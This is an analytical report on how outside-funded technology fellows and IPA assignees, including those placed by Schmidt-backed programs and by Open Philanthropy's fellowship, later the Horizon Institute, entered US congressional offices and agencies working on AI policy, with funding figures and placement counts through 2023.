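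Assignments can save money even when the government pays in full. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property, purchasing and some technology for other agencies, reimburses $175,000 a year for a senior academic and $125,000 for a junior one. That is about $62 to $88 an hour, compared with an average of $239 for contractors doing similar evaluation work.

#### Transparency

The lack of data results partly from choices OPM made. Around 1980 it required agencies to send it a copy of every agreement, and it alone decided which nonprofits qualified. Congress then cut off the act's grants to states in 1981, and OPM closed the office that oversaw the program. By 1989 it had two full-time positions for overseeing the program. In 1996 it stopped collecting the agreements and let agencies certify nonprofits themselves. GAO recommended in 2022 that OPM collect better data, but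 OPM objected that this would be a burden and discourage agencies from using the act.

Financial disclosure doesn't make up for the lack of public information about assignees. Only those in certain positions have to file a public report, and a detailee with a set of temporary, unclassified duties usually doesn't. Cui and colleagues conclude that the public has "little to no transparency" about who is serving, who pays them and who manages them. They want OPM to publish the number of assignees and the average cost split every year, along with names, home organizations and pay arrangements for senior assignees.

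#### Outside influence

The study's best evidence of conflicts comes from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. In the 1990s, a manager on assignment to the Pentagon from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million in purchases, about $11 million of which went to Livermore. The office asked for a conflict-of-interest waiver only after the manager had started. From 2011 to 2014, the deputy director of an industry-focused nonprofit ran the division of the housing department that developed rules for the organizations her nonprofit represented. The inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest."

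In both cases the conflict was with the home employer. The study doesn't test whether outside pay changes what assignees do, and it doesn't compare them with regular employees in similar jobs. The authors argue that the risk depends on the job, and that someone who awards grants needs closer watching than someone who does basic research. They favor wider use of the act because they think agencies would often go without the expertise otherwise.

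The authors have some stake in this because they work at Stanford, which lends faculty to the government, and several of their proposals would create more assignments for academics. Susan Athey, for example, went from Stanford to the Justice Department's antitrust division as chief economist. But their criticism that data is missing is hard to dispute, because they spent much of their effort working around the gaps.

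### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

The best-known dispute over the act involved OSTP, which advises the president on science and technology. OSTP has depended on borrowed staff for decades. In 2020, under President Trump, it had 25 political and career employees and 46 others, including 34 detailees and four IPA assignees. An October 2022 staff list had 136 names, although OSTP reported only 46 full-time-equivalent positions for that fiscal year.

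OSTP probably relied more on IPA assignments under Biden. It reported 32 assignees between January 2021 and August 2022, 18 of whom came from somewhere other than a college or university. The 32 include everyone who arrived during those 19 months, so they aren't directly comparable with the four who were there in 2020.

Some of the money for OSTP's borrowed staff came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. His philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, was legally a company and reportedly couldn't pay for IPA positions directly. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that could. FAS ran the Day One Project, which developed science policy ideas for the new administration and set up a "talent hub" in 2021 to place people in government. FAS funded the fellows' salaries while they worked for agencies.

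Politico's Alex Thompson first reported the arrangement in March 2022. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) took the story as a sign of how much Schmidt, a heavy investor in AI companies, already influenced federal AI policy.

The clearest example was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. In an August 2021 email, an OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who would join OSTP as a Day One fellow. The fellowship ended after six weeks, when Aidinoff became OSTP's acting chief of staff. The email suggests that officials chose Aidinoff and then looked for money, rather than that the donor placed an ally in the White House, but OSTP still relied on the donor.

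Schmidt Futures responded to the March report by calling OSTP "chronically underfunded" and saying that a group of nonprofits had pooled money for fellowships across the government. It also said it had supported OSTP's staff through the FAS talent hub, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. OSTP's staffing numbers support the claim that it needed help, but that need doesn't resolve the objection that a man with large investments in AI shouldn't be among those providing it.

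A broader accusation followed on December 22, 2022, when Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2022) announced a study by the watchdog group's Tech Transparency Project, which had counted at least 24 fellows in influential posts across the government. The report called Schmidt a "primary benefactor" of the FAS program and accused him of trying to install allies in key roles. Politico reported the same day that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials.

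The 24 fellows worked across the administration, so they can't be treated as a share of OSTP's 32 assignees. Schmidt Futures was one of more than 20 backers of the Day One Project, and the count doesn't show how much of any fellow's salary Schmidt Futures paid. But Politico reported that White House officials sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. A conference program listed one fellow at the Education Department as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow."

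The ethics laws fit this situation poorly. Section 208 covers the finances of assignees and their employer, which was FAS, and Schmidt was a donor to FAS. On a plain reading, his investments wouldn't by themselves have barred an FAS fellow from working on AI policy, even on a matter that affected a company Schmidt partly owned. Critics later made a similar argument about the Horizon fellowship and the foundation behind it.

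### Senator Grassley's review

Senator Chuck Grassley, the top Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, opened a review less than three weeks after the December report. He asked ten agencies for a full account of their IPA assignees, according to Federal News Network. In a letter to OSTP's director, Grassley (2023) listed some of Schmidt's reported investments: Google, the military AI contractor Rebellion Defense, the AI company Abacus.AI, and the AI and quantum technology company Sandbox AQ. He argued that an assignment must serve what OPM calls a "sound public purpose," and that serving a corporation or its shareholders does not qualify.

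Grassley asked OSTP to provide the following by January 24, 2023:

- the name, title and duties of every IPA assignee since Biden took office, and of those whom FAS had paid in whole or part
- the records behind each agreement, including decisions on salary, supervision and conflicts of interest
- all records that mentioned Schmidt, Schmidt Futures, FAS or the Day One Project, and all communications with those organizations
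- a description of how OSTP interviewed and vetted candidates

The letter raised the concern that outsiders couldn't check whether any fellow had made a decision to benefit Schmidt, though it didn't accuse any fellow of doing so. The first two items would have made checking much easier, since they were requests for much of the information OPM had stopped collecting in 1996.

The review doesn't seem to have produced a public result. Republicans were in the minority in the Senate, so Grassley couldn't force the agencies to answer, and neither he nor they appear to have published a list of assignees. A year later, Cui and colleagues still had to rely on news stories and records requests. Congress didn't narrow the list of eligible organizations. As of mid-2025, that list in the U.S. Code had last changed in 1994, when Congress added research centers.

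In August 2023 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission about its use of the act for senior positions and for long periods. FEDweek's *Comer Presses SEC on Use of Special Hiring Authority* reported that he was worried about qualifications, conflicts of interest and continuity. The objections were therefore not only about Schmidt. Some critics thought agencies were using the act to get around normal hiring, a complaint that a government task force had recorded in 1977.

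### Fellowships the government pays for

The government can avoid the donor problem by paying fellows itself, as GSA does through two programs for technologists. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program started in 2012 with 18 people and brings experienced technologists into agencies, usually for about a year. No class before 2023 had more than a few dozen fellows. The US Digital Corps, which the Biden administration announced in 2021, offers two-year positions to people early in their careers. Its first class, in 2022, also had a few dozen people.

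Fellows in both programs are salaried federal employees. They apply through an open competition, so they don't need to know someone at the agency or have an eligible employer willing to lend them. Digital Corps fellows can move into permanent jobs afterward, which OPM discourages for IPA assignees.

Much of the work in both programs involves building and improving digital services, and some agencies have asked Presidential Innovation Fellows to help them judge technology contracts. Neither program was designed mainly to supply AI policy advisers. Both were small for a government with more than two million civilian employees. FAS had placed at least 24 fellows, roughly as many as one class of either program.

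Government pay also has drawbacks. The agency has to find the money in its budget and keep the salary within federal limits, which is hard when the candidate could earn far more at a technology company. The programs also require people to leave their jobs and work full-time. Cui and colleagues point out that this rules out established experts who would gladly work for an agency one day a week. They propose that GSA run a similar matching program for part-time IPA assignments, with an open application once or twice a year. Such a program would make recruitment fairer, but outsiders would still have to file records requests to learn who paid each person unless GSA also published that information.

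## The Open Philanthropy fellowship becomes the Horizon Institute, 2021 and 2022

In the summer of 2021, Open Philanthropy announced the Technology Policy Fellowship. It would train people interested in AI or biotechnology and pay them to work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a Washington think tank. In 2022, the consultants who ran the program turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

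### Why Open Philanthropy started the fellowship

In its call for applications, Open Philanthropy argued that AI and biotechnology could profoundly shape society and that US government policy would affect how they developed. It considered fellowships a proven way for people to gain policy experience and find out whether the work suited them. It expected most fellows to be new to policy. The foundation had already offered funding to people interested in AI policy and biosecurity. The new program paid for a narrower range of activities but added professional training.

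Open Philanthropy was more direct about its aims in its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. It wrote that it wanted to "help grow the community of people" working where US policy met its "longtermism-motivated work." Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Many longtermists worry about AI and engineered pandemics because either could do damage that humanity never recovers from.

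The foundation hoped that some fellows would stay in government or policy jobs in Washington. It expected others to discover that government didn't suit them and to take AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organizations. It thought they would still benefit from understanding how policy is made and from keeping in touch with the people they had met. TechCongress's main goal, by contrast, had been to keep its fellows in Congress.

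Open Philanthropy told prospective applicants that a fellow's experience would be much the same as at TechCongress or AAAS. All three programs offered training, help finding a host and events with other fellows. Unlike the other two programs, Open Philanthropy's would also place people at think tanks and was especially interested in applicants who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies. It would still look closely at whether applicants suited policy work, as the older programs did.

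### Tracks, training and terms

The call for applications described four tracks:

| Track | Expected background | First term | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch fellow | Several years of professional experience and expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology; graduate degree strongly preferred | 12 months | 24 months |
| Congressional fellow | Similar experience and expertise; graduate degree preferred | 12 months | 24 months |
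| Think tank fellow | Several years of research and writing, and the same kind of expertise; doctorate or other terminal degree strongly preferred | 12 months | 24 months |
| Think tank junior fellow | Recent bachelor's or master's degree and an interest in AI, biosecurity or a related technology | 6 months | 12 months |

Open Philanthropy called these requirements "loose and somewhat flexible." By comparison, AAAS asks most applicants for a doctorate and generally requires US citizenship. Open Philanthropy accepted permanent residents but warned that they might not be eligible for jobs that need a security clearance. It didn't sponsor visas.

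Open Philanthropy was also flexible about technical knowledge. It wrote in the launch post that "technology expertise" was a looser concept in Washington than in San Francisco. Someone who had worked in health technology could usually present that experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity, even if they had never built a machine learning system. The foundation planned to give more weight to communication and personality than to knowledge, because it could teach people how committees work but would struggle to change how they got along with colleagues. A "technology fellow" might therefore be a lawyer or a public health specialist.

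Applicants had until September 15, 2021, to send a résumé, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation. The think tank tracks also required a writing sample. Outside advisers helped review the applications.

Fellows bound for agencies and think tanks would train for about seven hours a week for eight weeks and spend one weekend in Washington. They would then have two months to find a host. They could keep their jobs or continue their degrees during both stages. Open Philanthropy would introduce them to hiring managers, coach them for interviews and comment on their writing samples, but they were responsible for finding a host, and anyone who failed to find one had to leave the program.

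The congressional track was quicker and required fellows to move to Washington before they had found an office. They would train there full-time for three weeks in January 2022, then spend three weeks looking for an office, with pay from the start of training. A few might instead train in June. An "institutional partner" that Open Philanthropy didn't name would help with the training. The partner had placed all of the dozens of people it had trained, and the schedule looks much like TechCongress's, so TechCongress is a plausible guess.

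Open Philanthropy expected, with good reason, that nearly everyone would find a host. According to its call for applications, TechCongress fellows had received an average of seven offers each in 2020, and 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019.

In the call, Open Philanthropy promised "competitive" pay plus money for health care, moving and professional development. It would pay some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host wanted. A fellowship could be extended beyond the first term only if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. On paper, this gave the foundation a say in whether a fellow stayed in a Senate office for a second year, a kind of influence TechCongress doesn't give its funders.

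### Did applicants have to share the foundation's views?

According to the launch post, Open Philanthropy would look for the right level of seniority, "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities," fit for policy work, and some relevant expertise.

The wording was softer a year later, in a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 and that Politico quoted in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). In it, the foundation invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. But it also praised "ideological diversity" and said the program did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation." By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this language. Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told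 Politico that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

The 2022 wording is compatible with the denial, because someone can consider catastrophic risk an important subject and still doubt that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The 2021 wording is harder to reconcile with the denial, because "alignment" with a funder's priorities suggests more than interest in a subject. An applicant who thought the foundation was wrong to prioritize long-term risks would probably have been at a disadvantage in 2021. The denial may well be accurate for the classes that Horizon chose after it became independent.

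The biographies of the first class, which Open Philanthropy published in 2022, suggest that the foundation didn't recruit only from effective altruist circles, though they don't show what the fellows believed. Three of the 15 fellows had worked at organizations known for studying long-term or existential risks: Di Cooke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jassi Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Hadrien Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Others had worked on problems with existing AI systems. Michael Yang had done doctoral research on algorithmic fairness, and Krystal Jackson had worked on AI bias at the Census Bureau and organized for Data for Black Lives. Joseph Keller had been a lobbyist for the American Psychological Association and, before that, an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation.

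### The first 15 fellows

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class, or about $191,000 per fellow. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, provided the money and lists the same grant in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

The $191,000 is much more than a fellow's salary. The total covered grants to individual fellows, grants to some host organizations, and other program costs. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the split. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot put 2023 base pay at $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior fellows. If the 11 fellows and four junior fellows of 2022 had earned those amounts for a full year, their base pay would have come to about $1.4 million, or half the grant.

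Ten of the 15 went to think tanks. The Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Health Security took two each. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative took one each. Only five fellows worked in government:

| Fellow | Host office | Subject | Background |
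|---|---|---|---|
| Max Katz | Senator Martin Heinrich | AI | Doctorate in physics; worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, helping the Energy Department use its supercomputers |
| Julia Pan | Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science | AI | Degree in cognitive science; helped technology startups sell to the government |
| Lisa Einstein | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | AI | Studied computer science and international policy at Stanford |
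| Jess Rogers | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Biosecurity | Lawyer specializing in nonproliferation |
| Katarina Watney | Department of Health and Human Services | Biosecurity | Master's in public health; worked as a contractor on reducing biological and chemical threats |

The class had ten AI fellows and five biosecurity fellows, but only three of the AI fellows had government placements. TechCongress and AAAS each had far more people in Congress that year, but Open Philanthropy's two congressional placements stand out for where they were. Months before ChatGPT came out, Katz's portfolio in Heinrich's office included the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI policy. Pan's subcommittee was part of the Senate Commerce Committee, which later handled much of the Senate's AI legislation.

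The five also show how broadly Open Philanthropy used the word "technology." Katz and Einstein had strong computing backgrounds. Rogers and Watney knew a great deal about weapons and disease, but Moore did not have people like them in mind when he counted the technologists in Congress.

Watney joined H-CORE, a new office in the health department. Zwetsloot later told the Chronicle that a fellow had helped run the department's program of free home COVID tests and masks. That fellow was almost certainly Watney, the only member of the class who worked in the department. His work there is a good example of a fellow filling a staffing gap, though it had nothing to do with AI.

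The think tank placements could still affect policy, since congressional staff often ask think tanks for advice. But think tank fellows had no part in a senator's decisions, had no access to an agency's internal drafts, and were not subject to congressional ethics rules. The program's presence in government before ChatGPT therefore amounted to five fellows.

### How Horizon became a separate nonprofit

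Zwetsloot got the idea for the fellowship at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University that he had helped launch. He had a doctorate in political science and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. At CSET he led research on the AI workforce and, in 2019, helped hire staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and that it was often easier to teach a policy specialist the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical applicants somewhere to gain experience but found few programs for them.

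Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, so Zwetsloot already knew people there. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity that could receive donations. The foundation agreed to "incubate" the fellowship for a trial round, with Zwetsloot and others working as consultants. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the arrangement was meant to last until the consultants could set up their own organization and pay the fellows themselves.

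Zwetsloot and Levine both describe Open Philanthropy as hands-off even in the first year. Zwetsloot said he ran the project independently, and Levine said the foundation had no "active role" in choosing fellows, training them or finding them hosts. The 2021 documents suggest more involvement. Open Philanthropy published the selection criteria under its own name, kept a say over extensions and assigned a program officer, Luke Muehlhauser, to the fellowship. The consultants may well have made the day-to-day decisions, including whom to admit, but they were working for the foundation, under criteria that put alignment with its priorities first. "Independent" therefore describes Horizon from 2022 on better than it describes the 2021 fellowship.

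Zwetsloot also said that the plan was always to create a separate organization with several funders. But in August 2021, Open Philanthropy hadn't publicly committed to a second round. It expected to fund more fellowships but wasn't sure it could find enough good applicants or, especially, enough staff and contractors to run such a time-consuming program. A separate nonprofit with its own staff solved the staffing problem. Zwetsloot also thought the first round had shown that both hosts and applicants wanted the program.

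Horizon's tax filing for 2022, which Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces, lists two employees, executive director Zwetsloot and managing director Joan Gass. Each earned $33,750, which suggests that they were on the payroll for only part of the year. They also held two of the three votes on the board. Helen Toner, who worked at CSET, held the third.

Horizon spent $222,005 that year, mostly on reviewing applications for the class that would start in 2023. It made no grants and had no fellows on its payroll. This fits Levine's account that Open Philanthropy was still paying for the first class. People often call those 15 "Horizon fellows," and Horizon treats them as its first class, but Open Philanthropy announced and funded their fellowship.

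Horizon kept its ties to CSET for some time. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By 2024 Toner had left the board, and Horizon had four directors besides its two founders.

### Horizon's funding through 2024

Nonprofits have to publish their revenue but can usually keep their donors' names private. Some of Horizon's donors can still be identified, because foundations have to list their grants in their own tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives the following totals, and the last column shows how much of the revenue can be tied to Open Philanthropy:

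| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year's end | Tied to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,807,526 | All of it |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,895,280 | None identified |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $20,024,961 | None identified |

#### The launch money

Horizon's 2022 revenue is the easiest to trace. Grantable lists a grant of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and one of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related organization. Together, the two grants exactly equal that year's revenue.

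Good Ventures money counts as Open Philanthropy money for this purpose. Tuna and Moskovitz run the foundation, and OECD's *Good Ventures Foundation* notes that it has no full-time staff and makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows a tax year running from July 2022 to June 2023, which is probably why Grantable and the Washington Examiner both date the large grant to 2023. But Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of December 2022, so the money must have arrived by then.

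Horizon's own filing also supports this. Charities have to show the tax authorities that they don't depend too heavily on a few private donors, so Horizon added up the part of each private gift that exceeded 2 percent of its total support. That sum was $11,599,230, and 2 percent of its total support was $238,760. Together they make $11,837,990, exactly the size of the Good Ventures grant. Horizon therefore had one very large private donor in 2022, and the remaining $100,000 of its support matches the Action Fund's grant.

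Horizon's revenue doesn't include the $2.87 million for the first class, so Open Philanthropy and its affiliates had committed about $14.8 million in total to the fellowship and Horizon by the end of 2022. All of Horizon's funding in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. When Politico asked in October 2023 how much of Horizon's current funding did, Zwetsloot didn't answer.

#### The money in 2023 and 2024

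Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in November 2023 that the launch grants gave Horizon some "runway" but that it now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable lists $10,000 from the Amado Foundation that year but nothing under the Lonsdale name.

Grantable lists much larger sums for 2024, with $7,527,232 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage **donor-advised funds**, which are accounts that let people give money to a charity, take the tax deduction and later recommend where the money should go. The public filings name the organization that manages the account but not the donor, so the $10.9 million could have come from people with no connection to Open Philanthropy, from people close to it, or from both.

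The donors that can be identified gave much less. Over the two years, the Guardian of Angels Foundation gave $250,000, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation $75,000 and the Amado Foundation $25,000. Giving What We Can USA, part of an effective altruist group whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, gave $104,741. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended Horizon to donors in its *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which doesn't include the amount they gave as a result. Money from Giving What We Can or Founders Pledge shouldn't be counted as Open Philanthropy's just because the donors might well share its concerns.

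One large grant doesn't fit Horizon's accounts. Grantable lists a 2022 grant of $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also manages donor-advised funds. But the two grants tied to Open Philanthropy already account for all of Horizon's revenue that year, and the listed amount exceeds Horizon's entire revenue for 2023. With this grant included, Grantable's total is $30.1 million, while Horizon reported $29.4 million from all sources over the three years, including investment income. Grantable may have the wrong date or amount for this grant, or some of the other grants may have arrived after 2024. Leaving this grant out of any calculation is safer until someone finds the original records.

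Open Philanthropy and its affiliates provided at least 41 percent of Horizon's revenue from 2022 to 2024. The true share could be considerably higher if some of the donor-advised money came from the same people. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The filings show at least several donors but can't confirm their ideological range, because most of the later money came through accounts that hide the giver.

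The launch money also served as a reserve long after it arrived. Horizon's new revenue in 2023 barely exceeded its spending, so the reserve stayed about the same size that year. It would have paid for more than two years of spending at the 2024 level. It also earned investment income of $418,903 in 2023 and $532,264 in 2024.

Some of Horizon's money went to the older fellowship programs. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists total grants of about $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, but doesn't give their purpose. The grants may have covered training or pay for Horizon's fellows, since the plan in the 2021 call was to use partner organizations for both.

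Horizon relies on a written policy to guard against donor influence. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes. He said it also takes no policy positions and lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on. TechCongress has similar rules but also caps the share of its budget that can come from one funder, most recently at 25 percent. Horizon couldn't have met that limit in 2022, and critics of its role in AI policy soon made its dependence on one foundation a central complaint.

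## Who was in place when attention surged in 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the fellowship programs had about 50 fellows in Congress, but only three had AI among their listed subjects. Max Katz and Julia Pan came from the Open Philanthropy fellowship, and Julie Lin came from TechCongress. Katz and Lin both worked for Senator Heinrich. By October 2023, about 20 fellows in Congress had AI in their portfolios. Six belonged to a special AAAS group that hadn't existed in the spring. Most of the rest came through programs that already chose fellows every year, and went to offices that now wanted help with AI.

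### Counts at the end of 2022 and in October 2023

The table leaves out detailees and people on IPA assignments, because nobody publishes a current list of them.

| Program | Date | Fellows | In Congress | In agencies | Working on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, regular class | End of 2022 | 300 | 31 | 268 | Unknown |
| | October 2023 | More than 270 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AAAS, AI cohort | End of 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
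| | October 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| TechCongress | End of 2022 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 | 0 | 1 |
| | October 2023 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, later Horizon | End of 2022 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 10, of whom 3 in government |
| | October 2023 | 20 to 35 | At least 5 | Unknown | More than a dozen, including some at think tanks |
| Technology and National Security Fellowship | End of 2022 | Up to 9 | Unknown | At least 6 | At least 1 |
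| | October 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | End of 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | October 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Unknown |

The range for TechCongress at the end of 2022 comes from overlapping classes. Ten fellows started in January 2022 and ten more in June. Mid-career fellows served twelve months and early-career fellows ten (DemCast, 2022), so some of the January group had probably left by December. Both 2023 classes should still have been in their offices that October, though any fellows who had started ten-month terms in January were about to finish.

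Horizon's figure is a range for a similar reason. Fellows from 2022 could stay for a second year alongside the 20 people in the 2023 cohort. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico that spending on the fellowship would depend on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend, but the article doesn't give a number.

The regular AAAS class is the biggest gap in the table. At the end of 2022, AAAS had more people in Congress than all the other programs combined, and some of them surely worked on AI at some point. In July 2023 Axios named one, the mathematician Duncan Wright, who was helping Senator Todd Young research policy options and draft AI legislation. If a quarter of the 31 congressional fellows in that class had done similar work, they would have added about eight people to the total that summer.

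The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit tied to the caucus of Black members of Congress, had one technology fellow with Representative Barbara Lee and one with Representative Bennie Thompson. It described the first position as "presented by" Google and the second as "presented by" Facebook. This information comes from a December 2023 article, so the fellows may have arrived after October. Their work may not have included AI.

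The table supports firmer conclusions about Congress than about the executive branch, because fellows working on AI are harder to count in agencies. The National Security Innovation Network listed AI among the subjects on which its nine fellows for 2022 would advise the Defense Department, alongside microelectronics supply chains and technology purchasing. GSA's *New Presidential Innovation Fellows Will Design Lasting, Impactful Solutions for Government Services* announced 20 fellows at 13 agencies for 2023, but their main task was to improve services for the public.

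### The 2023 TechCongress classes

TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists ten people who started in January 2023 and ten who started in June. AI was among the subjects for half of them:

| Fellow | Started | Host office | Other listed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andre Barbe | January | Senate Commerce Committee, Republican staff | Semiconductors, data privacy, connectivity |
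| Ishvaraus Davis | January | Representative Jamaal Bowman, Democrat | Future of work, federal IT, transportation |
| Andrew Eich | January | House select committee on competition with China, Republican staff | Cybersecurity, data privacy |
| Devanshi Nishar | January | Senate Banking Committee, Democratic staff | Data privacy |
| Matthew Spence | January | Senator Bill Cassidy, Republican | Cybersecurity, privacy, customs, foreign policy |
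| Jasmine Suarez | January | Senate Homeland Security Committee, Democratic staff | Cybersecurity, defense procurement, federal IT |
| Wes Hurd | June | House Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee, Republican staff | Quantum computing, cybersecurity |
| Kelsey Ritchie Frierson | June | Senator John Thune, Republican | None |
| Anita Rao | June | Senator John Hickenlooper, Democrat | Data privacy, telecommunications |
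| Dylan Irlbeck | June | Senate Finance Committee, Democratic staff | Digital services, privacy |

Frierson was the only one whose sole listed subject was AI. The others covered it as part of a broad technology portfolio, which is normal for congressional staff. The ten were evenly split between the parties. Of all 20 fellows, nine worked for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, so TechCongress came close to the balance it advertises.

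TechCongress published short descriptions of the work of 19 fellows who started in 2022. Only Lin's mentions AI by name, though another fellow, Dev Jhaveri, worked on algorithmic discrimination. Ten of the 19 descriptions for 2023 mention AI, six from January and four from TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023).

Some of that increase may be a change in labels. Lauren Lombardo's work for Senator Ben Sasse in 2022 covered "current and emerging technology issues," which could well have included AI, and after ChatGPT people had more reason to use the term. Demand from the host offices is a better explanation than a change in selection, because the program probably wasn't choosing more AI specialists. Moore said it was "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. The January 2023 fellows had also almost certainly applied before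 ChatGPT came out, since selection takes at least eight weeks.

The fellows' backgrounds also suggest that an "AI fellow" in 2023 was often a technologist whose office needed someone to cover AI. Victoria Anderson had done research on AI and machine learning for national security at MIT, but the Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee assigned her to national security issues, with no mention of AI. Frierson, who worked on AI full-time for Thune, had a more general background in national security, startups and federal consulting.

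The same offices tended to host fellows repeatedly. Senators Wyden, Warner, Cassidy and Cynthia Lummis took TechCongress fellows in both 2022 and 2023, although the program's current guidance discourages hosting two years in a row. Several senators who became important on AI had hosted a technologist years earlier: Blumenthal in 2018, Rounds in 2019 and Thune in 2020. Offices with an existing interest in technology were more likely to ask for help, so a fellow's presence in an office active on AI doesn't mean the fellow made it active.

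TechCongress wrote that it would reach its goal of placing 24 technologists in 2023. The January and June lists have only 20, and the table uses that number.

### Horizon's 2023 cohort and Politico's "more than a dozen"

Horizon's second cohort started work in the summer of 2023. It had 20 fellows, and everyone in the first two cohorts had found a host, according to Horizon's call for the next round of applicants, which was reproduced in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of Horizon's fellows worked on AI or biotechnology and that one focused on space.

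The best public account of where they worked in the fall of 2023 comes from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It identified Horizon fellows in these congressional offices:

- **Senator Martin Heinrich:** an AI fellow, probably Katz in a second year
- **Senator Mike Rounds:** an AI fellow
- **Senator Todd Young:** a biosecurity fellow, who according to Young's office had "limited involvement in AI policymaking"
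- **Senator Richard Blumenthal:** an AI fellow who had come directly from OpenAI
- **House Science Committee:** an AI fellow

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators working most closely with Schumer on AI legislation. Of the five offices, only Heinrich's had hosted a member of the 2022 class, so Horizon had gained at least four congressional hosts in a year. Some of the fellows there may have been in their second year, because Horizon lets people spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government.

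Politico's figure of "more than a dozen AI fellows" covered congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, not Congress alone. The article named the RAND Corporation and CSET among the think tanks, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State among the agencies. In the 2022 class, seven of the ten AI fellows had been at think tanks.

The article also listed the workplaces of "current and former" fellows together. At least one of them, almost certainly Pan, had already taken a permanent job at the Senate Commerce Committee. Horizon no longer needed to pay that person, who is better counted as committee staff by then.

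Four of the five congressional fellows in the list worked on AI, and the fifth worked on biosecurity. Other outlets left out this distinction when they picked up the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Horizon was paying staff in the offices of Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who were helping Schumer regulate AI, but did not mention that Young's fellow specialized in biosecurity.

Horizon's presence in Congress remained small. In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted 15 congressional placements from all of Horizon's cohorts up to then, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. Four AI fellows in October 2023 was still a notable number given where they worked, but Politico's larger figure covers a network across Washington, including Congress.

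### How AAAS created an AI cohort in two months

In July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had dinner with AAAS's chief executive, Sudip Parikh, and asked whether the incoming class of fellows had any focus on AI. AAAS assembles only one class a year, and Mundie argued that waiting for the next one, in September 2024, would leave Congress with no specialists to advise it while it wrote AI legislation. He proposed a separate group of AI fellows for the congressional offices most involved. Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), a Politico article based partly on an interview with Mundie, describes what happened next.

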